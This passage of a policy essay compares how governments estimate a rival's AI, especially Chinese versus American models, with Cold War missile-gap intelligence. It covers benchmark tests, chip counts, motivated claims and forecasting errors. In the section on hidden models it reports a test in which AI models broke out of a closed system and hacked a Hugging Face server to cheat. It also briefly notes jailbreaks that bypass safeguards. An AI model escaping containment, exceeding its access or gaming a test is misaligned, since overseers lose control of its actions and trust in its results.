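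DeepSeek's figure and SemiAnalysis's could both be right, although one is 24 times the other. DeepSeek's described one training run, and the company said its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, while SemiAnalysis's was an estimate of everything the company could use. In August 2026, a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave unusually specific details of the company's computing. Even with those details, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asked what DeepSeek could realistically do with the chips it reportedly had.

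### Why a chip count is less informative than a warhead count

A planner who knows the number, explosive power and accuracy of a rival's warheads can calculate roughly what they would destroy. McNamara's planners made the same kind of calculation for the 400 US weapons they thought would devastate the Soviet Union. Chips are more like factory machinery, because what they produce depends on how their owner uses them.

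Suppose two countries divide their chips between training new models and running existing ones.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Share used to train its best model | 20% | 60% |
| Efficiency of its training methods | 1 | 1.5 |
| Effective training compute | 20,000 | 27,000 |
| Chips left to run models | 80,000 | 12,000 |

Country B trains with more effective compute despite having less than a third as many chips, so it may well have the better model, but Country A can run far more copies of its own. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how widely a country can use AI than to how capable its best model is. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that two Chinese developers with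 impressive new models were already having trouble serving everyone who wanted to use them.

The standard unit, the H100-equivalent, also hides differences between chips. ChinaTalk explains that analysts calculate it from a chip's peak speed, which the chip may rarely reach in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so a count based on peak speed probably overstates the computing power of Huawei's chips.

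Unlike a warhead, a trained model can be copied. Someone who downloads or steals one gets its abilities without needing the chips that trained it, though running many copies still takes a lot of chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year even though the United States had far more chips. Later tests suggest that they didn't quite catch up. But they came much closer than one would have expected from comparing Huawei's chip output with Nvidia's.

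### Tests of Chinese models

Several leading Chinese developers release their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This gives outsiders access that American analysts never had to a Soviet missile in service. The main official American tester has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it rented, using nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

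These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved, beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Type of task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 78 |
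| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 71 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Both models answered nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, so those questions could not show which model was better. PortBench was harder, and because CAISI had never published it, developers could not have trained their models on it.

CAISI combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

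CAISI then compared DeepSeek V4's score with those of earlier American models and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. A lag in months is easy to understand, but the gap in capability it represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American models improved twice as fast, a rival that stayed eight months behind would trail by twice as many points.

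Later tests showed a smaller lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December and about as good at hacking as one from February. That puts it roughly six months behind overall and four in hacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute got similar results. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that on 70 narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like an American model released 4.3 months earlier. The lag grew to almost seven months when GLM-5.2 had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network.

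UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, so even the best scores do not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

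### Objections to the tests

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and its political superiors have used its results to argue that America is ahead. When it found in September 2025 that earlier DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones, NIST, its parent institute, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also reported results that favour China. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the scores, which made it harder to pick the ones where American models did best.

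A stronger objection is that CAISI overstated its disagreement with DeepSeek. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model trailed the leaders by eight months, and said that DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

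CAISI's secret benchmarks prevent cheating, but outsiders can't use them to check its work. The scores also depend on how the tests are set up. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on mathematics when CAISI left out instructions that the model's developer had recommended. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. It based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so that score is much less certain than the others.

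When testers compared the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with those of American models, they turned off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. This was a sensible way to measure what the models could do, but not what a typical customer could do with them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the safeguards may also explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking, because a developer copying the public versions of American models would rarely see their best hacking. The results for GLM-5.2 don't fit this explanation well, because it lagged less in hacking than overall.

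Other measurements can make the gap look very small. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%. A gap of that size is easy to find on tests that both countries' models have nearly mastered, and the figure can't be converted into months. By contrast, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Most estimates in months lie between four and nine, which is fairly close agreement given how much the tests differ.

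### What stays hidden

These tests compare only models that developers have released, and a company's best model may still be unreleased. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, all produced by a model it had not released. Outsiders could read the manuscripts but could not test the model on anything else, and they learned what it could do only when OpenAI chose to publish the results.

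Accidents can also reveal something about a rival's AI. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast, the host describes an OpenAI blog post about a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a supposedly closed system. They then broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

Outsiders usually can't see a model until it is released, so the lag they measure between rivals is unreliable. Suppose a new Chinese model matches an American one released seven months ago. If the American developer finished its model four months before release and the Chinese developer only one month before, the true lag is ten months. If those delays were reversed, the true lag is four months. An outsider who doesn't know the delays can't tell these cases apart.

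Outsiders find it even harder to measure how fast a developer is improving. METR, an independent evaluator, needed Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 assessment. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A foreign government relying on published documents would have been misled in August, and in November it would have had METR's conclusion without most of the best evidence for it.

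Training methods are partly visible. DeepSeek publishes technical papers, and American firms look for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Chhabra said that Chinese models were six to nine months behind and might have been about 18 months behind without distillation. Nobody can check the 18-month figure, because the distillation did happen. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, estimated the American lead at around six months and thought China would have very capable models anyway. She added that each company can detect distillation only on its own service.

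A rival's military use of AI is hard to judge, as the Russian army was before 2022, because outsiders can read a government's plans but cannot easily tell how well its forces will perform. The Pentagon declared in its AI strategy of January 2026 that speed would win, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* complains that the budget did not reflect this. Someone in Beijing who took the strategy at face value would probably have overestimated what the Pentagon was about to do.

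Outsiders could also lose much of what they can see now. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers of frontier (the most advanced) AI models to get approval before sharing them abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought people had overreacted to the proposal, because open-source technology would get automatic approval. But if Beijing later made approval hard to get, foreign testers would lose their best source of evidence.

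### Who assesses foreign AI for the US government

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House staff to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The plan also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. Any results of these comparisons, which the plan called "AI net assessments", are presumably secret.

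CAISI's task was to assess the capabilities of American and rival systems and the state of international competition, but it has become a weaker source of public information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the centre has stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre has no permanent head, and its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials said its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could let politics influence its findings.

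The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

Private testers can provide some of the information that outsiders lack. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's safety evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but, according to Concordia AI, could not revise or veto it. A developer that commissions such a test still chooses which model to submit.

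Congress has shown interest in the subject but has not settled who should do the work. The House version of the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill would have required net assessments of China, according to a summary on Congress.wiki's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its bill for fiscal 2027, which its chairman said had a strong focus on "the global AI race". Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. The officer's job seems to be more about the agencies' own use of AI than about judging anyone else's. The Senate committee reported its own version in August, when neither bill was yet law.

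In 2023 three senators proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis to measure American progress in AI and other important technologies against that of rivals. Their bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Two months later Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the existing office whose work most resembled what the senators had proposed.

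## Who makes claims about Chinese and American AI, and what they gain

Outsiders can see little of a rival's AI, so governments rely partly on people who say they know more. Many of these people want something from the same governments, and they can gain by overstating or understating China's capability. A claim that Chinese AI is strong helps the case for subsidising American developers or freeing them from regulation, while a claim that it is weak suggests that export controls on chips are working.

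### Developers, contractors and chip sellers

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used fear of China since 2017. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Most of the examples in the table come from Transformer. The last is from *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review by a critic of export controls.

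| Claimant and date | Claim | What the claimant wanted | Evidence then or since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding | One official later judged it a sales pitch, and no such project has come to light |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would make America fall behind China | Lighter rules | Surveillance data did give Chinese firms some advantages |
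| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI, 2023 | China was spending three times more than America on AI | More military spending on AI | Chinese developers have invested far less than American ones, though military budgets are harder to compare |
| Campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests | The bill did not become law, so nobody can check |
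| David Sacks, White House, January 2025 | A new DeepSeek model showed that the race was "very competitive" | Fewer rules for AI companies | Later tests put leading Chinese models months behind, not years |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2025 | DeepSeek was weaker than its reputation but might come closer with more chips | Strict chip controls | Chinese models have stayed fairly close despite the controls |

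Sacks stood to gain from his claim, but he was largely right. Such a motive is more troubling when a single claim supports everything a company wants. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, and used China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases and looser copyright rules.

Defence contractors have a more direct interest. According to Transformer, Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and Palantir, a software firm, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The article does not show how much the firms' warnings contributed to this increase.

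Politicians have found the rivalry useful too. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. It opposes policies it says would help China gain "global AI superiority".

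Chip sellers want access to the Chinese market. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. This argument is stronger if Chinese firms can soon make good chips, because the controls would then cost American companies sales without holding China back for long. Supporters of the controls gain from low estimates of Chinese production. Anthropic, which supports the controls, cited an analysis that put Huawei's output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimate was lower, so the 4% figure was not suspiciously low.

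Chinese companies also have reasons to exaggerate China's strengths or weaknesses in AI. Huawei wants customers to think its chips are good. One of its executives said that its 910B chip reached up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models and beat it in some other tests, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the improvement over Huawei's previous chip was smaller than advertised. Chinese developers who want American chips, however, have reason to stress how badly they need them.

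### Advocates of controls and of cooperation

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want to keep advanced chips out of China, while others want to work with China on safety. The same foundation has funded both kinds of work, so knowing who paid for a study is a poor guide to its conclusion. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article criticising the idea of a US-China AI race.

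Careers can also give people an interest in these claims. Tarun Chhabra helped establish the export controls as a White House official and now works for Anthropic, which wants to tighten them. He may simply have kept the same opinion, but he also has a reputation to protect if the controls fail.

Safety campaigners gain from evidence that China is not racing, because it weakens the objection that American safety rules would let China win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the government cared more about spreading AI through the economy. Transformer's article relies on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two articles are not independent support for this view.

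Critics of controls can understate a threat. The Cairo Review's essayist wrote that the companies developing China's most advanced models had "little or no links to China's military". By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the Chinese army had obtained DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This makes the developers' civilian status much less reassuring, but it does not prove close ties, because an army can use a downloadable model without its developer's help.

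### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The programme would give leading AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and a top priority rating for their supplies.

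The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its full 2024 report, that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited engineers who thought Chinese models were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, who put Chinese firms at least two years behind. It also suggested that censorship might hold Chinese models back.

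Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He had co-chaired the commission's hearing on the subject, as testimony in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* shows.

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied on the day of publication in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all in the recommendations, and no evidence for Helberg's statement. In its 2017 plan, China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the industry was about $190 billion in today's money, less than a quarter of one forecast for the world market. Lovely thought this looked like ordinary industrial ambition. He also pointed out technical mistakes, including references to a nonexistent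 "ChatGPT-3" and a definition of AGI that didn't make clear whether it had to match people or surpass them.

The mistakes suggest carelessness but do not show that the recommendation was wrong. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a secret annex, so they may have had evidence that Lovely could not see. They did not list AI among the briefing topics, but the list was incomplete. A government might also want to build AGI first even if nobody else was trying, but that reason for a large programme would not be evidence that China was racing to build it.

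Lovely compared the episode to the missile gap. In one respect the case for alarm was weaker this time, because the secret estimates of 1960 had supported the claim of a gap, while the commission's published evidence showed America ahead. But within about two months DeepSeek had released two models that were much closer to the best American ones than a lag of one or two years would suggest. The commission had probably underrated China's models, and Helberg had claimed more about China's intentions than the published evidence supported.

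Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, supported Lovely with a report from the physicist Steve Hsu, who had been talking to officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one. People he met expected to copy any important American advance a few years later and make more money from it. His report is more persuasive because he had long argued that China would overtake the West. However, people working on a secret programme would be unlikely to have told him about it.

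Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won the race and built AGI, say, a year before China. Other countries would know AGI was possible and would start racing to build their own. Unless Washington was prepared to sabotage or bomb their programmes, its monopoly would soon end. Gwern thought the leaders of the original Manhattan Project should have faced this question once they knew Germany had no serious rival programme.

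The original Manhattan Project also shows why a mistaken fear can be reasonable at first. Germany decided in June 1942 not to rush to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The article still concludes that American scientists, who had little intelligence about the German programme, were right to press ahead that year. A crash programme that begins with such a fear needs regular checks on whether the rival programme exists.

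The public evidence since 2024 still does not show a Chinese race to AGI. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" towards it, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for one large effort. Some military writers take AGI seriously. In January 2025 the army's official newspaper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in its discussion pages, but this is not evidence of a programme.

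### Anthropic's two scenarios and Ding's reply

Anthropic offered an answer to Gwern's question in May 2026. It argued that a lead in AI could grow, because the best models would help to build their successors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the second, it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

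1. Computing power is the most important ingredient of advanced AI.
2. China cannot make nearly enough advanced chips.
3. Its models are nevertheless only months behind, because its developers smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models through distillation.
4. Closing these channels would therefore produce a much larger American lead.

Anthropic has good evidence that the channels exist. For example, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It is much less clear how far behind Chinese developers would fall without these channels, because they also have talented researchers and methods of their own. Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at its estimate of 12 to 24 months.

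The second scenario also resembles the present. Anthropic estimates that American models are now at least several months ahead, so its main warning is that a similar gap would be more dangerous once models are much more powerful. But its introduction mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", while the scenario has their models slightly behind. Someone who read only the introduction would think the threat was larger than the one in the scenario.

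The paper's proposals would benefit Anthropic by restricting its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from copying and promoting American AI abroad. Clark's description of DeepSeek as weak in 2025 suggested that controls worked. In 2026, Anthropic described Chinese models as close and concluded that the controls had loopholes. Both claims may be true, but if every result supports tighter controls, Anthropic should say in advance what would show that the controls had failed.

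Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Anthropic still makes a version of this argument, saying that close competition would push companies to release models without enough testing, but it now proposes a commanding American lead as the remedy.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questioned seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with its timing. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding accused Anthropic of moving the date to 2028. The accusation is not quite fair, because Anthropic wrote only that such systems should have arrived by 2028.

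Ding objected mainly to Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". He found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also disputed that China would be better at spreading AI through its economy and army. Chinese businesses, for instance, have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate.

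He accepted that AI might differ from electricity if it could improve itself, but thought organisations would still need time to adjust. One reader complained that he had not taken fast progress seriously enough. METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic supports that complaint, but it does not show that armies could reorganise any faster.

Each side's view of export controls depends largely on how soon it expects AI to transform national power. If that happens within two years, delaying China by one year could matter enormously. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have encouraged it to do so. Ding has a professional stake in the slower timetable because he wrote a book about it, and Anthropic has a commercial stake in the faster one.

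### What Chinese military writers say

American officials and executives have often warned that China is ahead in military AI or soon will be. Chinese specialists have tended to think that the United States is ahead. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020–22, more than half of them by authors in the armed forces or the defence industry, and found that most of the authors held this view.

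Naval academics wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for over forty years and had little combat data for training AI. They also worried about poor sensors, unreliable communications and weapons that nobody could test properly. Many doubted that commanders could trust AI to behave predictably, and some feared that it could start or escalate a war by accident.

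Bresnick chose these 59 articles from a set of 130 because they discussed obstacles, so they probably give a gloomier picture than Chinese military writing as a whole. He also warned that their authors might not know about secret advances, or might censor themselves. Some of them stood to gain from pessimism. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, for example, described the weakness of Chinese sensors and called for a policy to fund companies that would develop better ones.

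Chinese writers also use American plans to argue for Chinese programmes. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of 140 Chinese articles, cites one by an author from a large electronics company, who describes American plans to widen the gap with rivals and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up". Soviet weapons designers similarly used the Strategic Defense Initiative to argue for their own programmes.

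Newer work shows a larger Chinese effort, but these doubts remain. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles and found that many military decision-makers were beginning to recognise that AI would be hard to integrate and could create new weaknesses. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, about eight times as many a month as an earlier CSET study found in 2020, although the two studies may have gathered notices differently. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, its analyst Cole McFaul called the programme's "sheer ambition" surprising.

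Each side therefore has experts who see the other as ahead, which Bresnick calls an "inverse anxiety across the Pacific". The Chinese authors were closer to the truth on chips and models. Nobody outside the two governments can say with much confidence which army uses AI better. American officials may overrate China's determination to build AGI, and Chinese leaders may underrate how soon American companies could succeed.

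### The case that the danger is real

The best argument for taking Chinese AI more seriously is that Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips, so they might catch up if they got more. Chip shortages may also restrain the army less than companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pointed out that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that commercial customers do. Both points hold even if China is behind and does not want AGI.

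Hacking is the most worrying example, because a government could use a new model for it without retraining an army. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025. A hostile government with such a model could have used flaws like these before anyone fixed them. Ding accepts that this concern has some validity, since Chinese rules may require companies to report flaws to the state, but he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

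Other people could also use Chinese models to do harm. Anthropic cites a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards altogether. This danger would remain even if Chinese models stayed several months behind American ones.

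Those who doubt that China is racing rely on its present intentions, which could change. The low American missile forecasts of the 1960s also relied on a rival's restraint. Gwern expects that Chinese leaders would begin a crash programme as soon as an American company demonstrated AGI. China would start with skilled researchers and models close to the best, but would still need a great many chips.

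## Whether opacity would inflate estimates of AI more than estimates of weapons

By most estimates in months, the best Chinese models of 2026 were between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Those estimates compare models that outsiders could test. The argument that governments will exaggerate a rival's AI is mainly about what they cannot test, and it has five premises:

1. A rival can hide its best models, so its AI is harder to estimate than its missiles, and a cautious government will plan with a larger safety margin.
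2. A lead in AI might be decisive, which would make guessing too low more costly than it was with missiles.
3. A rival with a powerful secret model may look the same from outside as a rival without one, so silence is no reassurance.
4. Nobody can refute claims about hidden models, including claims by people who gain from a larger threat.
5. Governments will therefore discover their mistakes later.

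If all five are true, governments should overestimate a rival's AI by more than they overestimated Soviet weapons, and for longer.

### The safety margin for hidden models

Uncertainty can make a government that expects to be ahead plan as if it were behind. Suppose analysts think a rival is six months behind their own country, and their ministry considers preparing too little nine times as bad as preparing too much. Under the quantile formula that shops use to order stock, the ministry should prepare for a level the rival has only a one in ten chance of exceeding. That means planning for a rival about three and a half months behind if the standard deviation of the estimate is two months, but nearly two months ahead if it is six. The best estimate is the same in both cases, but an official who saw only the second planning figure would think the country had lost its lead.

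Outsiders can reduce this uncertainty by counting chips and measuring power use, because a developer can hide a model more easily than the machines that trained it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

Such counts can still mislead. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that they miss new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. But those officials had underestimated a Chinese developer, so the example shows that opacity causes errors, not that it inflates estimates.

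### Whether a lead would be decisive

Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead in AI could become decisive if AI systems did AI research without human help. Such systems might improve themselves until they became superintelligent, or vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The country that controlled them could then invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. A country that underestimated such a rival might never recover.

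The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, he argues that even a state with AGI could not count on destroying all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons, or on stopping every one it launched, because the state could not test such an attack under real conditions. The enemy could also use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a country that fell behind in AI would still have its deterrent while it tried to catch up.

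Leaders may still act on the belief that a lead would be decisive. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming attack could prompt a government to strike first, even if no such attack were possible.

Fear that a rival is about to win makes overestimates more dangerous as well as underestimates, because a government that wrongly believes this may attack. If missing an AI breakthrough does ten times as much harm as missing a missile programme, but a false alarm about AI also does ten times as much harm as one about missiles, the ratio between the two harms is unchanged and AI does not justify a larger safety margin.

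### Silence and claims that nobody can check

If a search would probably miss a secret model, finding nothing barely changes an analyst's opinion, so she keeps any overestimate or underestimate she started with. South Africa, for example, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that its rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not start a race. A lack of evidence about Chinese AI will inflate American estimates only if analysts already suspect a secret programme.

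AI companies are also unlikely to stay silent for long, because they need customers and investors, and a company loses sales while it hides its best model. A secret government programme would not need either, so a government's silence is weaker evidence that it is hiding nothing than a company's silence is.

Opacity can lower estimates of AI as well as raise them, because claims about hidden models are hard for outsiders to check, whether they are claims of strength or weakness. When Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", American satellites could eventually look for the missiles. Satellites cannot check a similar boast about an unreleased model. A rival may also have good reason to understate its abilities. Arnold suggests that a country that feared sabotage would spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. In addition,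 people who support export controls can gain from low estimates of Chinese AI.

### How long mistakes last

American officials took about four years to settle whether there was a missile gap, but about fifteen to learn what the site near Semipalatinsk was for. The table compares these cases with three others.

| Claim | Year it became prominent | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet lead in bombers | 1955 | Photographs of factories, and analysis of aircraft numbers | About 3 years |
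| Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles | 1957 | Satellite photographs and a spy's reports | About 4 years |
| Powerful lasers at one building in Sary Shagan | 1984 | A three-hour visit | 5 years, though the Pentagon disagreed |
| Beam weapon near Semipalatinsk | 1977 | A visit | About 15 years |
| Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | 2017 | Nothing so far | Unsettled after about 9 years |

The missile gap was easier to settle than the question of what the Soviets were building at Semipalatinsk, because missiles are large and have to be based somewhere. Photographs of Semipalatinsk showed the buildings clearly but not what they were for. But senior officials rejected the claim that the site was for beam weapons almost at once, so the official estimate was not wrong for the whole time the site's purpose was uncertain.

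Some claims about a rival's AI are easier to check than others. Outsiders can count chips in roughly the way they counted missiles, and they can test a newly released model within a few months, much faster than they settled the missile gap. A claim about a secret AGI programme is more like the claim about Semipalatinsk, because people may doubt it for years without being able to disprove it.

AI also changes faster than missiles did, so a mistake that goes uncorrected for the same amount of time matters more. If analysts took four years to establish what a rival's best model could do in 2026, several newer generations would have replaced it by then. They might never correct a particular mistake because everyone would already be arguing about the next model.

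### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low

Scientists were an important check on claims about beam weapons because they could explain why the known designs would probably fail. Sceptical experts have been less reliable about AI. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems.

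In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored this survey and other forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead generally took six to 18 months.

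| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on both tests than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still far too low. He thinks his main mistake was assuming that progress might slow to its pre-2024 rate.

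Not every group underestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The large exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error is worrying because hacking is one of the ways a rival could use AI soonest.

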